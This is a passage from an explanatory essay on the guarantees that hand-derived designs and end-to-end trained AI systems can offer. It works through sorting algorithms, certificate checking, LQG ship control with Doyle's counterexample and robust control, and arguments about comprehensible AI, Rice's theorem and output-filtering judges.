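# Designing AI from the Structure of the Task or Training It End to End: What Each Approach Can Guarantee

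## Two ways to build a system, and what it means to show that it is correct

Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. In the first, they work out from the task which components the system needs and what each must do, write those components, and argue that each is correct and that together they do the job. Proposals of this kind go by several names and are grouped here as *problem-derived design*. In the second, engineers choose a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and train it by adjusting the weights until its outputs score well on data. If the whole path from input to output is trained on one objective, with no hand-chosen steps in between, the result is an *end-to-end learned system*. Today's large language models are built mostly in the second way.

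The two approaches differ in what their builders can guarantee. A *guarantee* is a claim about behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, either for all inputs or with a stated probability. Sorting a list of numbers is a small enough task to show what a guarantee covers, what it takes to establish and what it leaves out.

### What a sorter must do

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system or component must do. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025) gives a specification for sorting in two parts. No item in the output may be larger than the one after it, and the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Given 30, 10, 20, the only correct output is 10, 20, 30.

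A program that always returns a row of zeros satisfies the first part, and a program that returns the list unchanged satisfies the second. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) scored the two parts separately for language models on lists of up to 256 items. On the simplest lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but only 0.912 for keeping the items the same. Another model, o3-mini, sometimes turned number words such as "three" into digits, so it returned a sorted list containing items that weren't in the input. Those models are old now, but the error is still a useful example because a test of order alone would have missed it.

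An exact specification can still leave out something people wanted. The two-part statement, for example, puts no limit on running time. It also allows records sorted by price to appear in any order when their prices are equal, which may annoy a user who had already arranged them by date. The difference between what somebody formally specified and what people wanted is the *specification gap*, which is small for sorting.

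### A written algorithm and a trained network

Bubblesort, a standard textbook method for sorting a list, divides the list into a left part and a right part, which starts empty. Each pass goes through the left part, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. This moves the largest item to the end of the left part, where it joins the right part. The proof of correctness uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every pass: the right part is in order, and nothing in the left part is larger than anything in the right. When the left part is empty, the whole list is therefore in order. The output is also a rearrangement of the input, because the program only swaps items. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the list or the size of the numbers, so a few lines of reasoning cover every possible list.

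In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint imagines someone who has never heard of sorting algorithms training a neural network to sort lists. The trainer knows exactly what a correct answer is, can generate unlimited examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not use it where a single wrong output would kill someone, because any set of tests contains a longest list and a largest number, and infinitely many inputs lie beyond them. To trust the network, Flint would work out what each piece of its layers does, write that down as fragments of program, and try to verify the result. Until someone does this, the network is a *black box*, a system whose behaviour people can observe but whose internal workings they do not understand well enough to predict what it will do.

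The worry raised by Flint's thought experiment has turned out to be justified. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each had two attention layers, stages at which every position in the sequence collects information from other positions. The networks reached 100% accuracy on lists of that length, but they used one of two different methods, depending on their random starting weights. Networks that used both attention layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Networks that relied on the first layer alone did not, and they also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order.

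The single-layer method works when the numbers in a list are some distance apart, as 16 numbers drawn at random from 1 to 128 usually are. It can fail on longer lists because their numbers are closer together, and a list as long as the range has no gaps at all. Random testing at the training length has almost no chance of exposing this fault. Sixteen numbers drawn from that range are consecutive less than once in 10¹⁷ draws, and the entire training run used about 246 million lists. In one set of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 26 learned the method that extends to longer lists, but they could not be told apart from the other 74 by their scores at the training length.

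This pattern is not a reliable rule for picking out good networks. It reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues looked at a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, where single-layer networks did better on longer lists. These networks accept only numbers from a fixed range, so larger numbers are not possible inputs. A *distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Moving from short lists to long ones is a very mild example.

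Writing a program by hand does not make it correct either. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove that TimSort, the main sorting program in the Java library, is correct, and found that it crashes on certain lists. TimSort cuts a list into stretches that are already in order, keeps their lengths in a table, and merges them. The programmers relied on the invariant that each length is greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. If that holds, a table of 40 entries is big enough for any list Java can store. But the code rechecks only the end of the table. Given the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, it merges 25 and 20 into 45, checks that 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and that 45 exceeds 30, and stops, although 120 no longer exceeds 80 + 45. The researchers used this error to build a list of 67,108,864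 items that crashed Java because sorting it required a 41st entry. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, cloud services and phones using TimSort well into the billions. After an earlier bug report, Java's maintainers had enlarged one of the smaller tables without fixing the cause.

An attempt to state what each part of the program relies on exposed the fault. A *contract* specifies what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. A proof about a whole program then has to show that whatever one part assumes, some other part guarantees. Java's sort, for instance, assumes that the function comparing two items is consistent, so that if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. In a report to OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, a user described a comparison function that subtly broke this rule. Lists of fewer than 32 items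 raised no error, and neither did some longer ones. The error appeared only with a pattern of data that occurred in live use.

### How known structure makes a proof cheap

Proving bubblesort correct required an argument about its invariant, but some designs are so restricted that a modest number of tests amounts to a proof. One example is a *sorting network* (unrelated to neural networks), which carries a fixed number of values along parallel channels. Its only components are comparators, each of which swaps the values on two channels if they are in the wrong order. *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives an example with four channels and five comparators, which act in turn on channels 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. They change the input 7, 2, 5, 1 to 2, 7, 5, 1, then 2, 7, 1, 5, then 2, 5, 1, 7, then 1, 5, 2,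 7, and finally 1, 2, 5, 7.

A comparator can only swap two values or leave them alone, so the output of any comparator network is a rearrangement of its input, which is half of the specification. We still have to show that the output is in order. Bundala and Závodný (2013) point out in *Optimal Sorting Networks* that there are infinitely many lists of whole numbers to check. Even if only the relative order of the items matters, ten different items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orderings. Far fewer tests are enough because of the *zero-one principle*, which states that if a comparator network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) describes this as a reduction from n! inputs to 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 tests for ten inputs.

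The proof replaces every number above a chosen threshold by 1 and every other number by 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so a comparator gives the same result whether the replacement happens before or after it. In symbols, if f is the replacement, then min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and likewise for max. The same is therefore true of a whole network of comparators. Now suppose a network sorts some list wrongly, putting a larger value ahead of a smaller one. If the threshold is the smaller value, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller becomes 0, so the output has a 1 ahead of a 0. The network produces this same output when given the zero-one version of the original list. So any network that fails on some list of numbers also fails on some list of zeros and ones.

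The argument can be followed by hand if the last comparator is removed from the four-channel example. The input 7, 2, 5, 1 then comes out as 1, 5, 2, 7, with 5 wrongly ahead of 2. If values above 2 are replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, the input becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order, so one of the sixteen zero-one tests catches the fault.

Passing the same 1,024 tests would show only that a trained neural network sorts those 1,024 lists. Its layers multiply and add values using weights set by training, and nothing guarantees that a network that sorts zeros and ones correctly will also sort other numbers. The designed network is easier to prove correct but less flexible, since it sorts lists of only one fixed length. Exhaustive testing also soon becomes impractical, because the number of tests doubles with each extra input, and 64 inputs would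 need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests. For larger sizes, designers return to reasoning. For instance, they can prove that a chain of comparators correctly inserts one more item into a sorted list, then repeat that step to build a network of any size.

### Checking each answer instead of the program

Even an untrusted sorter can be used if its output is checked. Namjoshi and Zuck have the sorter return a *certificate* with its output, a list of where in the input each output item came from. For the input 30, 10, 20 and the output 10, 20, 30, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. A separate checker confirms that the output is in order, that each output item matches the input item at its listed position, and that no position appears twice. The work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the list. The checker is about a dozen lines long, and they proved it correct with a proof assistant, software that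 helps people construct formal proofs. The checker works for any sorter, written or trained, because it depends only on the specification.

Making a program produce certificates can take much less work than proving the program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck compare the two approaches on the same kind of step in a compiler, the software that turns source code into something a machine can run. Proving a 1,000-line implementation correct took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of one expert's time. Making an implementation of that size produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three weeks.

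This arrangement guarantees that no wrong answer gets past the checker, a property called *soundness*. The system may still fail to give an answer. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and a good checker paired with a bad sorter will reject many lists. A sorting system can fall back on bubblesort whenever the fast sorter fails the check. Where no proved alternative exists, rejection leaves the user without an answer, which may be harmless or may be a serious failure. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) describes AI systems that supply certificates of this kind with their results.

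### Three grades of assurance

Claims that a system works come in three strengths. The strongest is a *proof for all inputs*, such as the argument for bubblesort or the 1,024 tests of a ten-input sorting network. Next is a *probability bound*, a proven limit on how often something goes wrong. The weakest is *measured performance*, a record of how the system did on the cases it was tested on.

Even the strongest grade covers only the statement that somebody proved. De Gouw and colleagues repaired TimSort and proved that the new version always finishes without crashing, but not that its output is in order or is a rearrangement of the input. Even this limited proof needed more than two million inference steps, thousands of them manual, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where the work took place. Nobody reads a proof of that size line by line, so confidence in it rests on software.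 The ideal is a *proof checker*, a small program that tests mechanically whether each step is valid. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues (2017) later proved the correctness of the other main sorting program in the Java library. They found that the code was right, though one of the invariants written into its comments was false.

Probability bounds differ in where the randomness comes from. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a checker that itself makes random choices. To test whether the output b is a rearrangement of the input a, it compares the products (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N) at a randomly chosen x. The products always agree if the two lists hold the same items; otherwise, they are different polynomials that can agree at no more than N − 1 values of x. For a list of 1,000 items, with x drawn from a billion possibilities,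 a wrong list has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and a second independent draw cuts that to less than one in a trillion. The bound holds for every list, including one chosen to fool the checker.

Testing can also produce a probability bound, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. A sorter that failed on 3 in every million lists would have only about a 5% chance of passing a million independent random tests. A million passes therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. A network that fails on every run of 16 consecutive numbers could easily satisfy that claim. Without the assumption about future inputs, the tests show only how the sorter performed on the lists tested. That is good enough for many purposes, particularly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

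### What there is to understand

Whether a system is a black box depends on what people understand about it, and in a system with learned parts there are three separate things to understand. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure people wrote to adjust the weights. The *arrangement of components* is which parts the system has, how they connect and what passes between them. The *learned content* is what the algorithm has stored after training.

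The sorting transformers show how much easier it can be to describe a network's design and training than to find out what it learned. Gatmiry and colleagues used a standard training procedure and a two-layer architecture that they had simplified to make analysis easier. Both can be described on a single page. To find out what the networks had learned, they ran a series of experiments in which they removed layers, forced attention onto chosen numbers and recorded what changed. Their account is still partly hypothesis. They think that in the networks that handle long lists, the first layer can supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second layer then searches below that limit.

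Disputes about "understandable AI" often depend on which of the three somebody has in mind. Mayer, in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, wants a system with algorithms that people understand and that stay fixed while only its world model changes, and expects such a system to be easier to reason about. A *world model* is the part of a system, or of a proof about it, that represents how the world behaves and responds to actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, also thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects that it will end up looking like noise as it learns and modifies itself, and doubts that having started from a short algorithm would then make it any safer.

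Most real systems mix the two approaches. In a language model, people choose the layers and write the surrounding software, while training sets the weights. AlphaDev, a system from the AI company DeepMind, is an example from sorting. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to guide a search for very short sorting programs, built one machine instruction at a time. For lists of three items, the search tested candidates on every possible ordering and found a program of 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. For five items, it found one of 42 instructions, compared with 46. Engineers have since added AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five items to a widely used C++ library, which contains the finished instructions but no neural network. One of the savings depends on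 a contract under which an earlier comparator guarantees that B is no larger than C, so the program can find the smallest of A, B and C by comparing only A and B.

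## Deriving a design from its task: a worked example

Unlike sorting, most of the tasks people want AI for involve uncertainty. Control engineering, the study of how to steer physical systems, includes a task that involves uncertainty but is simple enough that someone can derive a whole design by hand.

Suppose a ship should stay on a straight line. Let x(t) be its distance from the line at step t, positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step the crew make a correction u(t), and the waves add a random push w(t):

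x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller can't observe x directly and gets only a sensor reading y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is a random error. The pushes and the sensor errors are independent of each other and from step to step. Both follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes both distance from the line and large corrections. The goal is the lowest average cost per step over a long voyage. Engineers call this a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem, after its linear equations, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

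The obvious strategies do badly. If nobody steers, the pushes accumulate and the variance of x grows by 1 per step without limit. If the crew cancel each reading in full, with u = −y, they copy the sensor's errors into the ship's position and incur an average penalty of 5 per step. A better design has to estimate the ship's position and then decide how much of the estimated distance to correct, which suggests two components.

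### The estimator

The estimator combines all the readings and corrections so far into one estimate of x with the smallest possible average squared error. Before a new reading arrives, it predicts the position by adding the latest correction to the latest estimate. The error in this prediction has variance s. The reading is an independent guess at the same position, with an error variance of 1. The best blend of the two gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance. Here the reading gets a weight of s/(s + 1), and the error variance of the blend is also s/(s + 1).

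The next push from the waves then adds 1 to the variance. After many steps s settles at a value that reproduces itself:

s = s/(s + 1) + 1, which simplifies to s² = s + 1

The positive solution is s = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, so the weight on each reading is 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. If the last estimate was 2 and the crew corrected by −1.236, the prediction is 0.764. A reading of 1.764 is 1 higher than the prediction, so the new estimate is 0.764 + 0.618 = 1.382.

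This procedure is the *Kalman filter*, which Kalman (1960) introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* for much more general systems with many variables. *Filtering and Stochastic Control* (Mitter, 1996) describes its structure as a model of the signal plus an optimally weighted correction. When the noise is Gaussian, no other way of using the readings gives a smaller average squared error.

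### The controller

To derive the controller, assume for now that the crew know x exactly, and reason backwards from the future. Suppose that being at distance x adds Px² to the total cost from now on, for some number P that we have yet to find. The crew should then choose u to minimise

x² + u² + P(x + u)²

The first two terms are the cost of this step, and the last is the future cost from the ship's position after the correction. The total is smallest at u = −[P/(P + 1)]x, where it equals [1 + P/(P + 1)]x². This must equal Px², so P = 1 + P/(P + 1), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. Equations of this kind, in which a cost or a variance must be unchanged after one step, are called *Riccati equations*. The positive solution is again 1.618, so the crew should correct 0.618 of the distance at each step. The waves don't change this choice, because a random push adds the same expected future cost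 whatever the crew do.

The estimator and the controller lead to the same equation because estimation and control are mathematical mirror images, a *duality* that Kalman established in his paper. The gains, 0.618 in both cases, are equal only because every constant in this example is 1. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, connect the control problem to the Fibonacci numbers, whose successive ratios approach the golden ratio, 1.618.

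### The separation theorem

The crew don't know x, so the controller has to act on the estimate x̂, with u = −0.618x̂. This isn't obviously the best they can do. Perhaps they should steer more cautiously when they are unsure, or make some corrections just to learn more about their position.

The *separation theorem* rules this out for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic cost. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) shows that, when such a system moves in steps, the best policy estimates the state without regard to the control problem, then uses the estimate as if it were the true state. This works for the ship because the crew know their own corrections. Each correction shifts the true position and the estimate by the same amount, so it cancels out of the error x − x̂, and the error variance just after a reading is 0.618 however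 they steer. The theorem would not apply if, for example, the sensor became more accurate as the ship approached a lighthouse, since a detour might then be worthwhile.

The average cost per step also has two parts. A crew that always knew the exact position would still have an average cost of 1.618, because each push has variance 1 and P is 1.618. Not knowing the exact position adds 0.618, for a total of 2.236, the square root of 5.

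The argument is harder to make when time is continuous. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that the early literature often made the mistake of assuming without proof that steering has no effect on the estimation error. A non-linear steering rule makes the readings non-Gaussian, so a proof has to show that the rule can't extract extra information from them. W. M. Wonham's pioneering 1968 proof needed restrictive assumptions about the sensors, yet a popular textbook claimed that the theorem held "without qualification". The difficulty doesn't arise for the ship, because a correction made at one step can affect only later readings. Georgiou and Lindquist also extend the theorem to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise, including noise with sudden jumps. The controller stays the same, but the Kalman filter may no longer give the best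 estimate, in which case another estimator has to replace it.

### What the derivation explains

Every number in the finished design has a meaning that someone can state and check.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error variance | 1.618 | Uncertainty about the position just before a reading |
| Estimate error variance | 0.618 | Uncertainty just after a reading |
| Estimator gain | 0.618 | Share of the gap between reading and prediction that goes into the new estimate |
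| P | 1.618 | Extra future cost of being one unit from the line |
| Controller gain | 0.618 | Share of the estimated distance that each correction removes |
| Average cost per step | 2.236 | 1.789 for distance from the line plus 0.447 for corrections |

The division into parts also shows what to change when the task changes. If the owner fits a cheaper sensor with an error variance of 2, the estimator's equation becomes s² = s + 2, which gives s = 2, so the weight on each reading falls to 0.5. The controller stays the same, and the average cost rises to 2.618. According to Stanford's notes, the controller's gain doesn't depend on the noise, and the estimator's gain doesn't depend on the costs.

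On the task as written, no rule that steers by the readings can have a lower long-run average cost than the derived rule, and that includes a neural network of any size trained on any amount of data. The guarantee covers only the average, so the cost over a particular stretch of the voyage can still be much higher.

In this example, though, the optimal design is only slightly better than a cruder one. Suppose an engineer skips the estimator and corrects a fixed share of each raw reading, finding the share by trial and error. The best share is about 0.41, which gives an average cost of 2.261, about 1% above the optimum. The engineer would find a good controller this way, but would not learn from the trials that only 1% was left to gain.

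### When an action has a different effect from the modelled one

The derivation assumed that a correction of u moves the ship by u. Suppose it moves the ship by bu instead, for some fixed number b, because the rudder is stronger or weaker than the designers believed. The estimator's contract includes the assumption that b = 1, so with any other value the estimator adds the wrong amount to its prediction at every step. The estimator and the controller both still carry out exactly the calculations their designers gave them.

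To see whether the ship stays near its line, we can follow a disturbance around the whole loop. From one step to the next, disturbances grow or shrink by factors λ that satisfy

λ² − (1.146 − 0.382b)λ + 0.146 = 0

The loop is *stable*, meaning that disturbances die away, if both solutions are less than 1 in size, which happens exactly when b is between 0 and 6. When b = 1, both solutions are 0.382 and disturbances fade quickly. When b = 7, one solution is −1.43, so the ship swings from side to side and each swing is eventually 43% larger than the last. If someone wires the rudder backwards, so that b = −1, the ship runs off to one side at the same rate.

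Stability is a much weaker property than good performance. At b = 0.5 the average cost is 3.37 instead of 2.236. At b = 5 the loop is still stable, but the average cost is about 10.1 and the error variance of the estimate is about 2.26. The raw sensor readings, with an error variance of 1, would then be more accurate than the supposedly optimal estimate of the ship's position.

Even so, a range from 0 to 6 is generous. A crew who know x exactly and use the same controller gain have a narrower range, because their loop becomes unstable when b reaches 3.24. The estimator widens the range by making the ship respond less sharply to each new deviation. Someone who studied only this example might conclude that designs of this kind tolerate large modelling errors.

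### Doyle's counterexample

Control theorists had some reason to hope so. The range of b over which a loop stays stable is its *gain margin*. According to *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that, in continuous time, optimal controllers given the exact state tolerate a 50% reduction in the effect of their actions and an increase of any size. This raised the question of how much of that margin remains when the controller has only a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

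The full abstract of Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) is "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables and one sensor, and it is unstable without control. Let b be the action's actual strength divided by its modelled strength, q the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the random pushes relative to the sensor noise. The loop becomes unstable once b exceeds 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and an action slightly more than 1% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. Raising q and σ can make this margin arbitrarily small. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version with time steps of 0.1 seconds that is stable only when b is between 0.9802 and 1.0007.

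The separation theorem holds in Doyle's example just as it does for the ship. The estimator and the controller are each the best possible, and together they achieve the lowest average cost on the system as modelled. But the controller's guaranteed margin disappears when the two are joined, so a property proved for one component can fail for the whole system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that in discrete time there is no uniform margin even for controllers that see the whole state.

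Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be fragile, though the ship's controller isn't. Optimality alone does not determine how much modelling error a design can stand, so engineers have to check each one. They had already met the problem in practice. Safonov and Fan recount a 1970s design study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results.

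The problem still comes up in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), which compares LQG designs with a hand-tuned controller for aligning parts of LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, meaning it tolerated little unmodelled delay.

### Putting the error into the specification

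In *robust control*, the field that grew out of these failures, the specification describes a set of possible systems, and the designer must prove that the loop is stable for all of them. For the ship, the designer might write b = 1 + δ and require stability for every δ up to some size.

A central tool is the *small-gain theorem*. To apply it, we treat the modelling error as a separate component that takes in the intended correction and outputs the unwanted extra movement. The rest of the loop takes in that movement and responds with a further correction. Disturbances can't build up if the two together amplify every signal by a factor of less than 1 on each trip around the loop. For the ship, the rest of the loop amplifies signals by at most 1, and reaches that maximum for slow, steady disturbances. So the loop is stable for any error that amplifies signals by less than some fixed factor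 below 1.

For a constant error, this means that b can be anywhere between 0 and 2. The exact calculation with λ gave a wider range, from 0 to 6, but it assumed that b never changes. The small-gain theorem's guarantee also covers a rudder whose strength varies from moment to moment, as long as b stays within fixed limits inside the narrower range.

The largest amplification over all frequencies is called the *H∞ norm* ("H-infinity"), and designers can choose a controller to keep it below a limit. *State-space solutions to standard H_2 and H_∞ control problems* (1988) gives formulas for such a controller. It again comes from two Riccati equations, and its structure resembles the separation into estimator and controller, but the two halves are no longer fully independent. In the fuller treatment published under the same title, *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*,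 the product of the two Riccati solutions must also stay below a bound set by the chosen limit. The work on gravitational-wave detectors combines the approaches by minimising the LQG cost subject to an H∞ bound, which improves the margins.

A robust design usually performs somewhat worse on the system as modelled. Doyle suggested designing the estimator for extra, fictitious noise, and Lee and colleagues note that this protects against model error but somewhat reduces performance once data are plentiful. The new guarantee also assumes that the real error belongs to the set the designer wrote down, so if that set requires b to be positive, the guarantee doesn't cover a jammed rudder.

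### The same task for a learned controller

Training a controller instead of deriving it does not remove the fragility. In an LQG problem the best linear controller is unique, so a learning algorithm that fully minimised Doyle's cost on a simulation of Doyle's system would produce a controller with the same behaviour and the same tiny margin. The fault is in the specification, which measures performance on one exact model and ignores tolerance of errors in that model. The derivation at least makes the assumption of an exact model visible, and an engineer can vary b in the equations and see where the loop fails, whereas with a trained network someone would have to think of testing a different b.

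Learning has its own advantage if the data come from the real ship, because they contain information about the true b. An engineer can estimate the model from data and derive the controller as if the estimate were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, for any given LQG problem, the resulting loop is stable once the estimation error is small enough, and that the bound on the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error. How small the error must be depends on the problem, and for a fragile one it may have to be tiny.

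Lee and colleagues show how much data this can take, using a discrete-time problem modelled on Doyle's. One number σ (not the σ in Doyle's formula) sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control. As σ shrinks, the cost of the best controller levels off, but the extra cost of learning it from N recorded runs grows in proportion to 1/(Nσ^1.5). If σ is 100 times smaller, the learner needs 1,000 times as many runs to do equally well. This is a lower bound for large amounts of data, and it applies to any algorithm that turns recorded runs into a stabilising linear controller, including one that never builds an explicit model.

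More data can't fix a wrong assumption about the form of the system. In another of their examples, the learner estimates one of the two numbers that describe the effect of an action and assumes a slightly wrong value for the other. The estimate is right on average, but the extra cost remains however many runs the learner records, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

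## The case for AI whose parts are designed and understood

Every number in the ship's controller has a meaning that an engineer can state and check. Some researchers want the same for AI in general, including systems far more capable than any controller. They argue that people can trust a complicated machine only if they understand its parts, and that proofs are much easier when builders restrict their methods from the start than when they inspect an arbitrary system afterwards.

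### Parts that come with an accurate description

In *Search versus design*, Flint starts from how people ordinarily build things. A carpenter framing a shed knows that timber is strong and easy to cut to length, and doesn't need to know how the sawmill works. A programmer knows that one command stores a row in a database and another returns it, and can ignore how the database arranges its memory. Flint calls such a description a *helpful story* if it is simple and accurate, meaning that someone who relies on it won't be harmed or surprised. A part together with its helpful story is an *abstraction layer*. A helpful story is similar to a contract, but it is informal and doesn't have to be proved.

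Design, in this account, alternates between two activities. In *construction*, the builder puts existing parts together until something works, and learns how the materials really behave. In *factorisation*, the builder reorganises the result into pieces that each have a helpful story, and can then forget the details. Builders who never reorganise end up with a system that nobody can follow. Flint kept notes on construction while writing a small program to manage cloud computing projects. A server returned the error "403 Forbidden", which by convention suggests a problem with permissions. Flint found by experiment that this server also returned it when a project did not exist. Builders who fix all the parts in advance miss such evidence.

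Flint defines an artifact as *comprehensible* if it is an abstraction layer made from comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of work connecting the parts to the whole. That limit lets someone check a very large system one level at a time. A car is comprehensible in this sense, but a neural network that tells cats from dogs is not. The network has a helpful story as a whole (a picture goes in and a label comes out), but nobody knows how to divide it into parts that have stories of their own.

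On this view, training constructs a system without factorising it into parts that people can understand. Flint argues that very few of the networks that can do a task are tidy inside, and that training selects only for performance, so even a network that started out tidy would probably become less so. This is plausible but not proven, since training might produce some kinds of order for other reasons. A later section covers the separate dispute over how much of a network's learned knowledge people can read.

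Flint is also sceptical of explanations added from outside. Mike Wu and colleagues trained medical networks so that small, readable decision trees would approximate their outputs. On one task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85–90% of test cases. In the rest, a doctor who consulted the tree would read an explanation of the opposite answer.

People can sometimes trust a system without understanding how it works. Flint accepts that tests are enough for simple artifacts, and a checker that has been proved correct can make an untrusted sorter safe to use. The argument for understanding is strongest where tests cover too little and nobody can easily check each answer. Flint's example is aviation, where US regulators approve a new aircraft based on test flights and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

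The practical difficulty is that design moves at the pace of human thought, while training improves as computing power grows. Flint therefore proposes automating design with software that produces artifacts and their helpful stories together. Researchers might modify learning algorithms to do this, or study engineers at work and automate part of what they do. Flint says that nobody yet knows how, and that factorisation is the more mysterious half. The essay is a call for research and does not include such a system. AlphaDev shows that an automated search can produce a short program instead of a network, but its search rewarded programs for being correct and efficient, not for being easy to explain.

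### What Rice's theorem rules out

The argument for restricting how AI is built comes from ordinary software. Programmers who need a secure program usually limit the language and patterns they use, because even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. For example, one short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have been trying for more than eighty years to prove that it stops for every starting number. An engineer who needs a loop that must stop can avoid the question by writing one that counts down from a fixed number.

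People often support this advice with *Rice's theorem*, proved in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as whether it sorts every list correctly, but not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof starts with the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

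No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, we could write a program B that runs M on i, ignores the result, and then bubblesorts whatever list it was given. B sorts correctly if M stops on i, and otherwise never returns a list. Testing B would therefore tell us whether M stops on i, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

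The proof needs only small changes to cover other properties. To show that no perfect test for forbidden outputs exists, we make B give a forbidden output after M stops, since a program that never answers never gives one. B then avoids forbidden outputs exactly when M runs forever.

The theorem rules out a test that always answers, is always right and works on every program. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the proof for bubblesort shows, or build a sound checker that sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, but there are usually far too many.

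Rice's theorem doesn't separate designed systems from trained ones either. A handwritten program with an open-ended loop can be as hard to decide about as any other program. A standard neural network always stops, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network whose input is L bits long has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so exhaustive testing would settle any question about its outputs. The obstacle is the number of tests, as it was for large sorting networks. The better argument for restricting construction is that known structure can reduce the work a proof takes, as the zero-one principle did.

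### Building from operations already proved acceptable

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system built from these in a finite number of steps also has the property, so the method gives infinitely many proven systems. They call a system *aligned* if each of its outputs passes a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture.

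The reasoning is valid, but it depends on finding operations that preserve the property. Melo and colleagues show this for halting by noting that each layer of a network takes a finite time, so a finite stack of layers does too. They don't give comparable operations for acceptable behaviour in general, and a system built from good parts isn't always good. In Doyle's example, the controller's guaranteed margin disappeared when the controller had to rely on the estimator.

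The method that Melo and colleagues do work out is a filter. The judge checks each output of the model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a standard output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns therefore passes the judge, provided that the model and the judge always halt. This guarantee is correct, but it holds equally for a trained network that nobody understands. It therefore supports putting proved checks around learned parts, which a later section discusses, more than designing the parts. The filter also moves the difficulty into defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main problem in practice.

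They emphasise halting because a judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A language model that works in a loop, as AI agents do, may never finish, and a judge of single outputs doesn't settle whether a long series of them is acceptable. One remedy is a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps, whatever the model is doing. Another is to give the system the utility function

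U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

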